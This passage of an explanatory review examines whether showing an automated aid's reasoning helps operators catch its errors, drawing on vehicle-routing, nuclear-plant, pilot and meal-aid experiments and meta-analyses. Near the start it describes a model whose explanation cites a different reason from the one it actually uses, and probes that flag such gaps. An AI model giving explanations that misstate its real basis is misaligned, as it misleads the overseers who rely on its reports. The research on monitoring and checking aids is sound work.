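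People don't always use a check well, even when it is easy to do. In the hiring experiment, the personality score was on the screen and participants knew that the model lacked it, but those who saw the model's reasoning still agreed with the model more than those who didn't. Deciding for themselves first did not prevent this. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked a language model's claims to evidence in research papers. The interface made people trust the model less, but didn't significantly change how much they relied on it.

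Checking an explanation's claims against the case also can't replace faithfulness when the operator needs to know about the aid itself. If the bank's aid rejects an applicant because of her postcode but the explanation cites her low income, a loan officer can confirm that her income is low and still not know that the aid penalizes people for where they live.

Methods that inspect a model's internals might eventually fill some of this gap. One approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something about an answer from the model's internal activity. Young describes research that uses probes to look for information about an answer's correctness that is missing from the written reasoning. Like a warning light, such a probe could alert an operator to a doubtful answer without showing the rule behind it. The operator would also need to know how often the probe is wrong.

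## Does showing the aid's reasoning improve decisions?

The uninhabited-vehicle task avoids the problem of unfaithful explanations because the experimenters control both the Recommender's calculations and the graph that displays them. Participants can also easily check the graph against the map beside it. These conditions make the task an unusually favorable test of whether displayed reasoning helps.

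Showing the aid's reasoning improved decisions in the 2024 experiment, but only because participants accepted more of the correct advice. Other experiments with the same task show how often this happens and suggest some reasons. Tests with nuclear operators and airline pilots show how far the results extend to professionals.

### Aids that are right 65 or 90 percent of the time

In their 2023 experiment, Gegoff and colleagues varied the Recommender's reliability and the transparency of its display. They assigned 193 students and members of the public to four groups, each of which completed 120 missions. The Recommender was reliable on 65 percent of missions for two groups and on 90 percent for the other two. At each level of reliability, one group saw the high-transparency display and the other saw a medium version. The medium version showed the final scores as bars, but not which factors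 the Recommender had included or how much it had added for each. To find a fault, participants had to work out the score from the map and compare it with the bar.

Participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. The percentages cover both the recommended plan and the information, so a mission counted as unreliable if the Recommender was wrong about the storm, even if it named the right vehicle.

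Participants using the medium-transparency display scored fewer hits with the 65 percent reliable aid than with the 90 percent reliable aid, a gap of about one standard deviation. The gap was small and not statistically significant with the high-transparency display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that high transparency removed the extra disuse that an unreliable aid causes.

However, a hit in this experiment also required participants to judge the information correctly, so a lost hit was not always disuse. The less reliable aid gave inaccurate information more often, and the medium display made inaccuracies harder to spot, so participants may have lost some hits by overlooking faults. The researchers largely ruled this out by analysing 90 missions that were identical for both aids, including whether the advice was right, and finding the same or stronger effects. But even on these missions,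 some participants with the less reliable aid may have accepted the right plan while wrongly suspecting the information.

The extra detail in the high-transparency display did not help participants catch wrong advice. When the aid was 90 percent reliable, participants with that display rejected 65 percent of its wrong recommendations, about the same as the 67 percent rejected by those with the medium display. Participants with the high-transparency display rejected more of the wrong recommendations, 76 percent, when the aid was 65 percent reliable.

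The drop from 76 to 65 percent is less certain than the result for hits. Participants with the better aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each, so their individual rates were imprecise. The effect of reliability on rejections also did not differ significantly between the two displays. The drop had little practical effect in this task, since 11 percent of 12 recommendations is about one extra mistake in 120 missions. The effect would be much larger if a single mistake could ground a ship.

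### Checking a good aid less

Gegoff and colleagues suggest that participants with the better aid checked its information less. They base this on models of supervisory monitoring, in which people look at information more often when it is likely to be useful and easy to get. Checking was less likely to be useful with the better aid, because a full check would find a fault on 10 percent of missions, compared with 35 percent with the poorer aid.

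The decision times fit this account. Correct decisions took 14.3 seconds on average with the 90 percent aid and 17.2 seconds with the other aid. They took 13.5 seconds with the high-transparency display and 18.0 with the medium one. But a display may also speed up decisions by letting people check the advice faster. The researchers say they can't tell whether participants skipped the information or looked at it without understanding it, and they recommend eye tracking to find out.

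Alternatively, participants may have checked both aids equally carefully but wanted stronger evidence before overruling the better one. This would be sensible, because an apparent fault in the better aid is more likely to be the operator's own mistake. The table shows the best strategy for an operator with a d′ of 2, assuming that the two kinds of error are equally serious and that the percentages refer to correct plans.

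| Aid's reliability | Best c | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.31 | 90% | 76% |
| 90% | −1.10 | 98% | 46% |

An ideal operator would reject even less of the good aid's wrong advice than the participants did, so their lower rejection rate doesn't prove that they were careless. But the same change in strategy should have raised acceptance of correct advice from 90 to 98 percent, and acceptance did not rise significantly among participants with the high-transparency display. This somewhat supports the idea that they checked less, although the strict definition of a hit makes the comparison inexact.

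Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, directly measured whether participants checked an automated aid's advice. Participants assigned unmanned vehicles to missions with the help of an imperfect aid, and could pay to verify its advice with a calculator. The researchers used financial incentives to make some decisions riskier than others.

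When the risk was high, participants verified more of the advice and were more likely to reject wrong advice. A more transparent display made them verify less and did not make their decisions more accurate. It also removed the extra time they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions.

Loft and colleagues regard the reduced verification as a benefit, which it is if the display gave participants the same assurance with less effort. If they only felt more assured, they would be vulnerable to faults that the display could not reveal, such as an old weather report. The experiment shows that people verify less when the display gives them more information, but not that verifying less would be safe in other settings.

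Higher stakes may not reliably make people more careful. In one 2025 experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues told 73 students that mistakes on missions marked "high risk" would reduce their bonus the most. The students rejected wrong advice no more often on those missions than on the others.

Telling people to check an aid's advice has also failed to improve their decisions. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was inappropriate received messages telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not improve their accuracy, though a more transparent display did. Skitka similarly found that students told to verify an aid's instructions made as many errors as before.

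### Accepting more correct advice without catching more errors

The 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues also combines results from six experiments that used the vehicle task, including two new ones. On average, participants accepted more correct advice, had a higher d′ and made correct decisions faster with the high-transparency display than with the low-transparency one. They were also more inclined to agree with the Recommender. Their correct rejection rate did not change significantly.

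People can get better at telling good advice from bad without rejecting more of the bad if they also become readier to agree. The table shows this with the rates for participants without confidence labels in the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues. If these participants had only become readier to agree, the rise in hits would have come with a fall in correct rejections to about 61 percent. They must therefore have got some useful information from the display, but their greater readiness to agree cancelled out the improvement in catching errors.

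| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, observed | 85% | 72% |
| More agreement, no better judgement (calculated) | 91% | 61% |
| High transparency, observed | 91% | 73% |

This tradeoff suits operators who lose most by rejecting good advice, but offers little to those mainly concerned with rare, fatal errors in the aid's recommendations.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. Gegoff and colleagues cite research in which people used an aid less accurately when it was more transparent, because they became biased towards agreeing with it. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged an agent's plans for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. When the agent was more transparent, participants accepted more correct plans and rejected more wrong ones.

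The two new experiments in the 2025 paper gave weaker results than the earlier four. In the one with 73 students, the high-transparency display raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.92 and moved c from −0.30 to −0.48, but d′ did not improve. These participants seem to have become more willing to agree with the aid without getting better at judging its advice. The researchers suspect that mixing the two displays at random from one mission to the next prevented participants from settling into a way of using the graph. Participants also had six seconds to study the weights and environmental factors before the advice appeared, so they may have needed the graph less.

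The other new experiment, with 88 students, showed each display in a separate block of 50 missions. Hits rose again, but the overall test for differences in d′ fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The gain depended on practice. With high transparency, d′ was clearly higher among participants who saw the displays in their third block, but not among those who saw them in their first. Each comparison involved only about 60 people, so the result is tentative. If it is replicated, a brief trial with beginners will underestimate how much a detailed display helps trained operators.

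Some researchers think people stop thinking for themselves when an aid recommends an answer. If so, a designer could show the aid's calculations without the recommendation. Gegoff and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, another saw the bars with final scores, and a third also saw the factors behind those scores.

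Participants chose better vehicles, and chose them faster, when they had a recommendation. The additional information significantly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation. But participants were worse at judging whether the system's information was accurate when they had a recommendation.

This is a reason to keep the recommendation if only the choice of vehicle matters, but a drawback if the operator is also supposed to notice and report faulty equipment, such as the 737's altimeters.

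### Nuclear operators and airline pilots

Students learn the vehicle task in an afternoon and have no professional habits to rely on. Experiments with professionals are rarer, and in most of them participants do more than accept or reject advice.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two, the automation worked on individual parts of the plant. It included controllers, which keep a quantity such as a water level at a set value, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation took over carrying out procedures.

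Van de Merwe and colleagues report that the transparent version of the component-level automation showed automatic activity next to the component concerned. It also had separate displays for monitoring controllers and programs in detail, and gave crews spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing. With this version, crews responded faster to upsets, detected more process deviations and were more successful at tasks such as completing a start-up sequence.

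The content of the messages may also have mattered. In the first experiment, the messages told operators which equipment had failed but not why, and transparency made no difference to operators' ratings of their own situation awareness. In the second, operators gave higher ratings when the messages also included the cause. These ratings may reflect confidence as much as knowledge, so they are weaker evidence than the improvements in speed and detection.

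In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold while operators supervised and intervened when necessary. Dedicated displays showed which part of the sequence the agent was carrying out, its past and current actions, and any alerts. Without these displays, operators had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The displays did not help operators achieve their goals, and operators who had them detected fewer process deviations and verified less of the system information.

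Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators could not monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Operators without the displays had to keep watching the plant's readings, which may be why they noticed more.

Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that the benefits of transparency extend from component-level automation to agents. Their caution is sensible, but the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the way crews saw its activity. Operators might have followed the agent and the plant together if the agent's actions had appeared beside the pumps and valves they affected. Comparing the two layouts with the same agent would show whether the problem was the agent or the display.

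Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, report a NASA experiment closer to the vehicle task. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours of experience, acted as ground dispatchers who had to divert aircraft. Each pilot handled six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure. An automated planner recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft.

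The basic display gave the recommendation and a few facts about the runway and approach. A fuller version added the planner's estimated chance of landing on the first attempt, such as 55 percent. The fullest version also gave reasons, such as conditions on the route or at the runway. With any version, pilots could look up the weather reports and airport charts behind the recommendation, or ask the planner about other airports.

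As transparency increased, pilots trusted the planner more and checked its advice less. They looked up the weather report or chart for 61 to 65 percent of recommendations with the basic display, compared with 28 to 44 percent with the fuller versions. Whether they looked for alternatives depended on the risk.

| Pilots who explored other airports | Recommendation only | With chance of landing | With chance and reasons |
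|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The planner put the chance of landing on the first attempt at 80 percent or more for low-risk aircraft, but at only 40 to 65 percent for even the best option for high-risk aircraft. Pilots who saw a low figure kept looking for a better option. They apparently believed the planner's estimate of the risk but doubted that it had found the best airport.

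Almost all of the change in checking came from the percentage, and adding the reasons made no detectable difference. The experiment therefore supports showing the likely outcome more than showing the reasoning. A low chance of landing doesn't mean the recommendation is wrong, because every other airport may be worse.

Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. With every display, pilots agreed with the planner between 73 and 95 percent of the time, which left little room for a rise. With only 12 pilots, the experiment could also have missed a real effect.

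A more basic limitation is that the planner always recommended the best option its algorithm could find. The experiment included no deliberately wrong advice, so it could not measure how often pilots would correctly reject such advice. Pilots who stopped checking the recommendations saved time without any penalty, but the same habit could have been dangerous if the planner had been using an outdated weather report.

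### Three reviews of the evidence

Reviewers have combined the experiments in different ways and reached different conclusions. Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 articles and kept 17 that reported peer-reviewed experiments in safety-critical fields, compared degrees of transparency, and measured situation awareness, workload or performance. Most of the experiments took place in military settings, and 12 of the 17 used participants who were not experts in the field. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

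The review reports promising effects for people who respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it, generally without additional workload. The results were unclear for people who only monitor an agent. Few of those experiments measured performance, because participants had no task besides monitoring.

Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each experiment found an improvement, a decline or no effect. They did not pool effect sizes because many papers reported too few statistics. A tally like this can hide a real benefit. If transparency improved performance by 0.4 standard deviations and each experiment compared two groups of 30 people, only about a third of the experiments would find a statistically significant benefit, and the rest would be counted as "no effect". A tally can also overstate the benefit if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results.

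A meta-analysis avoids the first problem by averaging effect sizes. Sargent, Walters and Wickens published one in 2023, and Tatasciore and colleagues cite it among the reviews that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, but not with slower decisions or higher workload.

In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) found 46 eligible experiments, 30 of which measured task performance, and pooled ten studies that compared similar changes in transparency. She writes in her summary of this work, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, that the results do not establish that transparency improves performance on average, even in studies comparable to those ten.

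| Review | Evidence | Method | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 experiments in safety-critical fields | Tally of results by type of task | Promising for proposals and supervision |
| Sargent, Walters and Wickens | 81 studies | Meta-analysis | Favourable |
| Rajabiyazdi | 10 studies pooled, from 46 eligible experiments | Meta-analysis by amount of added information | No demonstrated average benefit |

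Rajabiyazdi's result is not evidence that transparency has no effect. She measured each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation, and used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. Such a model produces two ranges. The confidence interval covers plausible values for the average effect, and the prediction interval covers plausible values for the effect in a new system. The 95 percent intervals are approximately

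confidence interval = m ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = m ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where m is the average effect, SE is its standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. The value of t depends on the number of studies, and for ten it is about 2.3.

Suppose ten hypothetical studies have an average effect of 0.2, with a standard error of 0.14 and a τ of 0.4. The confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.47, so the average effect could be zero or a worthwhile benefit. The prediction interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.2, so making another system more transparent could make its results much better or much worse. The prediction interval is more relevant to a designer deciding about one system.

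Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with a machine-learning aid. The display explained the aid's decisions with a graph of feature weights, a set of decision rules or both. She found no evidence that these explanations improved reliance, trust, performance or workload, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a small benefit.

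### Why the reviews disagree

One reason is that the reviews included different studies. Van de Merwe and colleagues left out experiments outside safety-critical fields, such as those on loan applications, and their search ended in January 2021. They report that none of their studies found that transparency made decisions about proposals less accurate, but Gegoff and colleagues later cited research that found it did. Rajabiyazdi included only randomized experiments that had comparable changes in transparency and reported suitable statistics. These criteria made her comparison cleaner but left her with few studies. She had also not yet assessed the studies' quality or the risk of publication bias.

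The six vehicle-task experiments are comparable in nearly every respect, so their overall gain in d′ is fairly convincing evidence that transparency helps in a task where people can check numbers on a graph against numbers on a map. This is compatible with Rajabiyazdi's result, because a benefit in such tasks could disappear in an average that includes very different tasks. Averages can also hide differences between people. *The benefits of automation transparency* (2025), for instance, found gains only among participants with better control of their attention.

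Researchers also mean different things by "high" transparency. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, the comparison display showed little more than the weights. In the 2023 experiment, the comparison display already included the final scores, so the high-transparency version added much less. The NASA experiment added the projected outcome first and the reasons second, which reverses the order in the SAT model, where reasons are Level 2 and projections are Level 3. Comparing the middle and top displays across these studies would therefore measure the effect of reasons in one study and of something else in another.

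Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found inconsistencies even among displays based on the SAT model. Some designs put information from one level of the model into another, and interfaces from the same research facility differed. Performance did not always rise with each level, and Bhaskara also noted that the highest level did not always produce the best outcome. These results are hard to interpret because a failure at "Level 3" might come from the projections, a cluttered screen or something else the designers added.

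Even within one experiment, the conclusion can depend on the outcome measure. The table gives the overall effects of transparency in the 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues as Cohen's d, calculated from their published statistics. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Effect of high rather than medium transparency |
|---|---|
| Speed of correct decisions | About 0.8, faster |
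| Hit rate | About 0.7, higher |
| Correct rejection rate | Below 0.15, direction uncertain |
| Trust | Below 0.15, direction uncertain |

This experiment would count as a clear success in a meta-analysis that measured performance by hit rate, but as showing no benefit in one that used the correct rejection rate.

Researchers disagree about whether less checking is good or bad. Loft and colleagues counted it as a benefit because it saved effort without reducing accuracy, and Sadler and colleagues saw it as a sign that transparency helps people rely on automation. Van de Merwe and colleagues classed it as worse performance in the third nuclear experiment, in which crews also missed more deviations. An experiment can settle this for a particular display only if the aid is sometimes wrong and the researchers report how many of its errors people caught.

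## Showing more without overloading the operator

Every item on a display takes time and attention to read, but an extra item can still reduce the operator's effort if it shows something they would otherwise have to work out. In the vehicle task, a participant can add a storm's 14 minutes to a 30-minute journey or read the total from a bar on the Recommender's graph.

Suppose an item takes r seconds to read, the same fact takes w seconds to work out, and operators would otherwise work it out in a proportion p of cases. If they read the item every time, it saves time on average when

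p × w > r

If adding up a journey takes five seconds and reading the bar takes one, the bar saves time as long as participants would otherwise do the sum on more than a fifth of missions. An item that nobody would have worked out always costs time, but it may be worth showing if it prevents mistakes. If it lowers the chance of a mistake by e, and a mistake is as bad as L seconds of delay, the item is worthwhile when

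p × w + e × L > r

Adding up the factors on the map can also reveal the aid's mistakes, and neither formula takes this into account. A participant who only reads 30 minutes from the bar won't discover that the Recommender left out the storm.

### How much to show

In a US Army study, *The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning*, Wright, Boyce and colleagues (2015) measured both the time that extra information takes and the failures it prevents. Participants guided soldiers through a simulated town, choosing between three routes at each of ten decision points. One group saw a map with the routes coloured green, yellow or red according to how much time and energy they would take. A second group also saw the exact figures, in a text box and a bar graph. The third group saw all of this plus a graph predicting the totals for the whole mission.

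In one experiment, 60 people had to make sure the soldiers had enough energy left at the end. In the other, another 60 people also had to manage the battery and fuel of a robot travelling with the soldiers.

| Information shown | Total decision time, soldiers only | Total decision time, soldiers and robot | Failed missions, soldiers and robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured routes | 85 s | 92 s | 12 of 20 |
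| Exact figures added | 103 s | 158 s | 5 of 20 |
| Predicted totals added | 103 s | 183 s | 3 of 20 |

Nobody failed when participants had only the soldiers' energy to manage, so more information could not have prevented any failures. With the robot, the exact figures added 67 seconds to the mission and cut the failure rate from 60 to 25 percent. By the formula, they were worth showing if a failed mission was worse than about 190 seconds of delay (67/0.35). Participants could not work out these figures from the colours, because red could mean high energy use, a long journey or both. The predicted totals may have made no difference, since the further changes in time and failures were small enough to be due to chance.

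The extra time doesn't prove that people were overloaded. With the robot, the groups with more information got faster with practice, and by the tenth decision they took about as long as the group with only colours. Wright and colleagues did not measure workload. But some of the information seems to have been wasted. Most people who saw the predictions did not find them useful, perhaps because the training had not explained them well enough. Many participants who failed said they had relied on sources unsuitable for the task.

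Even relevant information may not help if people can't combine it quickly enough. In a simulated command task, 24 people sent units to capture targets on a grid, using one, five or nine reports of each target's position. Each report had a 50 percent chance of being right, and wrong reports were off by one square. Combining several reports could therefore reveal a target's exact position. For example, if one report gave C7 and another gave C9, the target had to be at C8.

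A program that combined the reports perfectly captured targets much faster with five or nine reports than with one. People took an average of 19 seconds with one report and 21 seconds with five or nine, a difference that could be due to chance. They might have done better with a single position calculated from all the reports, but they would then have depended on the calculation being right.

In a version for pairs, each team saw reports from two sources, one 90 percent accurate and the other 10 percent. Teams took an average of 13.2 seconds to capture a target when the display didn't show which source was better, and 17.0 seconds when it labelled them the wrong way round. Correct labels cut the time to 11.2 seconds, but the improvement over no labels may have been due to chance.

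### Where to put it

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether transparency increases workload. Tatasciore and colleagues found that it lowered workload in the vehicle task, both in 2024 and on average across the vehicle-task experiments they combined in 2025. In Gegoff and colleagues' 2025 experiment, participants reported lower workload when the graph showed the factors behind each score than when it showed only the scores, presumably because they no longer had to work out which factors the Recommender had used.

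*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* also found that transparency improved performance without increasing workload or response time, and contrasted this with earlier research in which both increased.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues found in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* that a transparent display, which showed what the automation was doing and why, clearly increased workload compared with a plainer display. Twenty-four US Army aviators tracked a moving target, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for warning lights, all at once. Software estimated how busy they were and either took over one of the tasks or suggested that they hand it over. The aviators understood the situation better with the plainer display, and they were better at predicting what would happen next.

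One difference is that the Recommender's graph in the vehicle task shows numbers that participants need for their decision and would otherwise have to calculate. An explanation of why the software is proposing to take over the radio doesn't help anyone track a target or manage fuel, so it adds more reading to an already busy screen.

The position and format of the information may also matter. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) tested a graphic drawn on the aircraft it described. They asked 24 engineering students to look at pictures of two aircraft and press a key if the two were on course to collide. Some students saw a red triangle attached to one aircraft. The two would collide if the tip of the line showing that aircraft's speed and direction was inside the triangle.

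| Measure | Without the graphic | With the graphic |
|---|---|---|
| Rated difficulty (0–10) | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Collisions detected | 79% | 93% |
| Time to detect a collision | 4.6 s | 2.5 s |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Time spent looking at the aircraft with the graphic | 29% | 57% |
| Time spent looking at the other aircraft | 25% | 13% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance. Most of the false alarms with the graphic seem to have come from misreading it. They were most common in six pictures in which the line crossed the triangle but the line's tip was outside it, meaning the aircraft would miss each other.

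Students with the graphic looked at the other aircraft about half as much. This did no harm in the experiment, because the graphic was always right, but it could be dangerous if the graphic relied on a faulty sensor.

In Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments, crews likewise benefited from information placed next to the equipment it described, but not from a separate display. Differences in position may therefore explain some of the conflicting workload results. But Eisma and colleagues compared a graphic with no graphic, and the nuclear experiments did not isolate the effect of position. A direct test would give two groups the same facts, with one group seeing them as labels beside the data they explain and the other as text in a separate panel.

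### Letting operators choose

Vogl and colleagues recommend a plain display by default, with more detail on demand or in particular phases of a flight. They did not test this arrangement in their experiment, but Tatasciore and colleagues did in their two 2025 experiments with the vehicle task. Tatasciore and colleagues reasoned that people who asked for the detailed graph would study it more carefully.

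In the experiment with 73 students, participants previewed each mission for six seconds and then chose the low- or high-transparency display. In the experiment with 88 students, the low-transparency display appeared by default and participants could click to add the detail. Both experiments also included missions on which participants could not choose the display. The detailed display opened without penalty or delay.

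Participants chose it on only 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in the other. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it and 16 always did. In the experiment with previews, participants rated missions as harder when they chose it (5.5 out of 10) than when they did not (3.9). They did not choose it significantly more often when a mistake would cost them more money.

When participants had the choice, they accepted more correct advice in both experiments than with the fixed low-transparency display, but they were no better at telling good advice from bad than with either fixed display. In the experiment with previews, they also became more willing to agree with the Recommender, so some of the increase may not reflect better judgement.

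Having the choice didn't reduce workload either. Participants in the preview experiment reported higher workload when they could choose, even though that part of the session was half as long. In the other experiment, workload did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. Correct decisions were faster with the fixed high-transparency display than with the fixed low-transparency one, but times with a choice did not differ from those with either fixed display.

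Tatasciore and colleagues also describe a study in which people who requested information as they needed it decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, with similar accuracy. This is a reason not to make operators page through explanations, but it doesn't show that requesting information is better than seeing it all on one screen.

A more basic problem with detail on demand is that operators need a reason to ask for it. A difficult mission is a sensible reason, but automation can also give bad advice on an easy one. The officers on the Royal Majesty would not have opened a panel about the GPS receiver's data, because everything on the bridge suggested the receiver was working.

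### Letting an algorithm choose

If operators are poor at knowing when they need more information, an algorithm might decide for them. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built one for a simulated search mission. Participants searched 15 buildings as fast as possible and chose light or heavy armour before each one. On average, half of the buildings had gunmen inside. A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added a 20-second penalty.

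A robot surveyed each building and recommended which armour to wear. It was right 70 percent of the time. The low-transparency display showed the robot's finding and recommendation. The medium version added a bar showing how much danger the robot's sensor had detected, and the high version added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The algorithm uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when important facts can only be inferred.

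1. It treats the participant's trust and workload as hidden states, each of which is either low or high.
2. It observes whether the participant follows the recommendation and how long they take to respond. Akash and colleagues estimated the link between states and observations from 196 people. In the high-trust state, people agreed with the robot 98 percent of the time, and in the low-trust state they disagreed more than 99 percent of the time. The average response took about 0.7 seconds in the low-workload state and 3.0 seconds in the high-workload state.
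3. It updates the probability of each state with Bayes' rule. If the model expects an 80 percent chance of high trust and the participant then rejects the advice, the probability of high trust falls to about 8 percent.
4. It estimates how each display would change these states, given what the robot is recommending and whether its last recommendation was right.
5. It scores the expected results with a reward function.
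6. It selects the display with the highest expected reward over the current building and later ones, with later buildings counting for less. To simplify the calculation, it assumes that trust and workload will be known exactly after the next step.

The reward function is

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

where R_T is minus the expected search time, including penalties, and R_W is minus the expected response time. The weight ζ (zeta) sets how much good decisions matter compared with fast ones. At ζ = 0.5, a second of searching counts the same as a second of deciding, and the algorithm never showed the thermal images. At ζ = 0.91, a second of searching counts about ten times as much. The algorithm then showed the images when the participant very probably had high trust, to discourage them from agreeing without thinking.

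Akash and colleagues tested the algorithm with three values of ζ on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people. Among the fixed displays, the high-transparency one produced the best decisions but slower responses than the other two. All three versions of the algorithm fell between the fixed low- and high-transparency displays in decision quality and speed. The version with ζ = 0.91 produced better decisions but slower responses than the fixed medium display.

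The algorithm therefore lets designers choose a balance between speed and accuracy, but it did not beat the best fixed display on either measure. Picking displays at random would probably also give results between the two extremes. Comparing the algorithm with random selection would show whether tracking trust and workload improves results.

It is also doubtful that the model measures trust, because its high-trust state is almost the same as having just agreed with the robot. Someone who ignored the robot and always wore heavy armour would seem to trust it whenever it recommended heavy armour and distrust it whenever it recommended light armour.

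That person would be following a good strategy. When the robot reports no gunmen, it is wrong 30 percent of the time, so a search takes an average of 9 seconds in light armour (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23) and only 7 in heavy armour. Without other evidence, participants should have worn heavy armour every time. Even knowing for certain whether gunmen were inside would reduce the average search only from 7 seconds to 5. The thermal images could therefore save such a person at most 2 seconds per building, which is less than the 2.3-second difference in response time between low and high workload. Participants could not have worked this out in advance, because nobody told them how often the robot was wrong.

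Akash and colleagues point out another limitation. They built the model from missions in which the display stayed the same, but the algorithm could change the display from one building to the next. Frequent switching may stop people from developing a routine for using a display, as Tatasciore and colleagues suspected when they mixed two displays at random.

### Attention and time pressure

The benefit of transparency can depend on an operator's attention control, which is the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore distractions. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity*, participants did the vehicle task with no, medium or high transparency. Transparency made participants with better attention control more accurate, but did not benefit those with poorer attention control.

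The paper suggests that this could matter for selecting and training operators as well as for designing interfaces. But the researchers could not assign people good or poor attention control, so other differences, such as general reasoning ability, might explain the result. If attention control is the cause, a display that requires less searching and comparing should help the people who don't benefit now.

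Operators may also have too little time to use the information they see. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation*, gave participants in the vehicle task either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With less time, they used the advice less accurately and reported higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy overall, but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

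Transparency may still help under time pressure. A detailed display could raise accuracy by the same amount at both time limits, leaving the gap between them unchanged. But designers shouldn't expect transparency to make up for a deadline that is too short, and they should put the most important facts where an operator can find them within a few seconds.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A display can also make people think for themselves before they see the aid's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs "cognitive forcing functions". They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting substitute that had fewer. A simulated aid identified that ingredient correctly in 75 percent of meals. The analysis covered 199 people.

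The ordinary designs showed the aid's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence figure when the aid was uncertain. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, decide before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

| Measure | No aid | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
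| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the aid was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the aid when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced misuse, but when the aid was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without an aid. Overall accuracy barely changed. These averages imply that when the aid was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time with the ordinary designs and 67 percent with the forcing designs. Worse decisions when the advice was good therefore offset some of the reduction in misuse. That would be worthwhile if following wrong advice is a more serious mistake than rejecting good advice.

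The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. This is a reason to avoid the 30-second wait, which is longer than the time limit in the vehicle task. Asking for a decision before showing the advice also takes time, because the operator has to solve every case without help.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, but these differences could be due to chance. The conflict between liking and performance is clearer when comparing individuals, because those who liked or trusted their design more tended to do worse when the aid was wrong.

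Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether the forcing designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the aid was wrong, the share of this group who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent with the designs. For everyone else it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. But the two groups improved almost equally at finding the right ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefits depends on the measure.

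Later experiments suggest that deciding first often isn't enough to prevent overreliance. In Chen, Gao and Liang's hiring experiment and Matschak and colleagues' car-price experiment, all participants answered before seeing the advice but still showed signs of overreliance. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice from the start, so we can't tell whether deciding first reduced overreliance.

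### A layered display for the Recommender

These results suggest a way to redesign the Recommender's display. In the invented mission described earlier, the Recommender leaves out a storm that adds 14 minutes to Vehicle 1's journey, and therefore wrongly recommends Vehicle 1. We will also assume that weather reports can be out of date, to make the question about source realistic.

| Layer | What the participant sees | When it appears |
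|---|---|---|
| Confidence | "Vehicle 1. Right on 60% of similar missions" | Always, as one line |
| Rule, on the map | Beside the storm: "+14 min, counted: 0" | Always, for every factor on either path |
| Rule, as a graph | Bars with the three scores for each vehicle and their weights | Always, unless the participant closes it |
| Source warning | Beside the storm: "Report 50 min old" | Only when a report is too old, its age is unknown or sources disagree |
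| Source details | The station and time of each report, and earlier readings | When the participant clicks on a factor |

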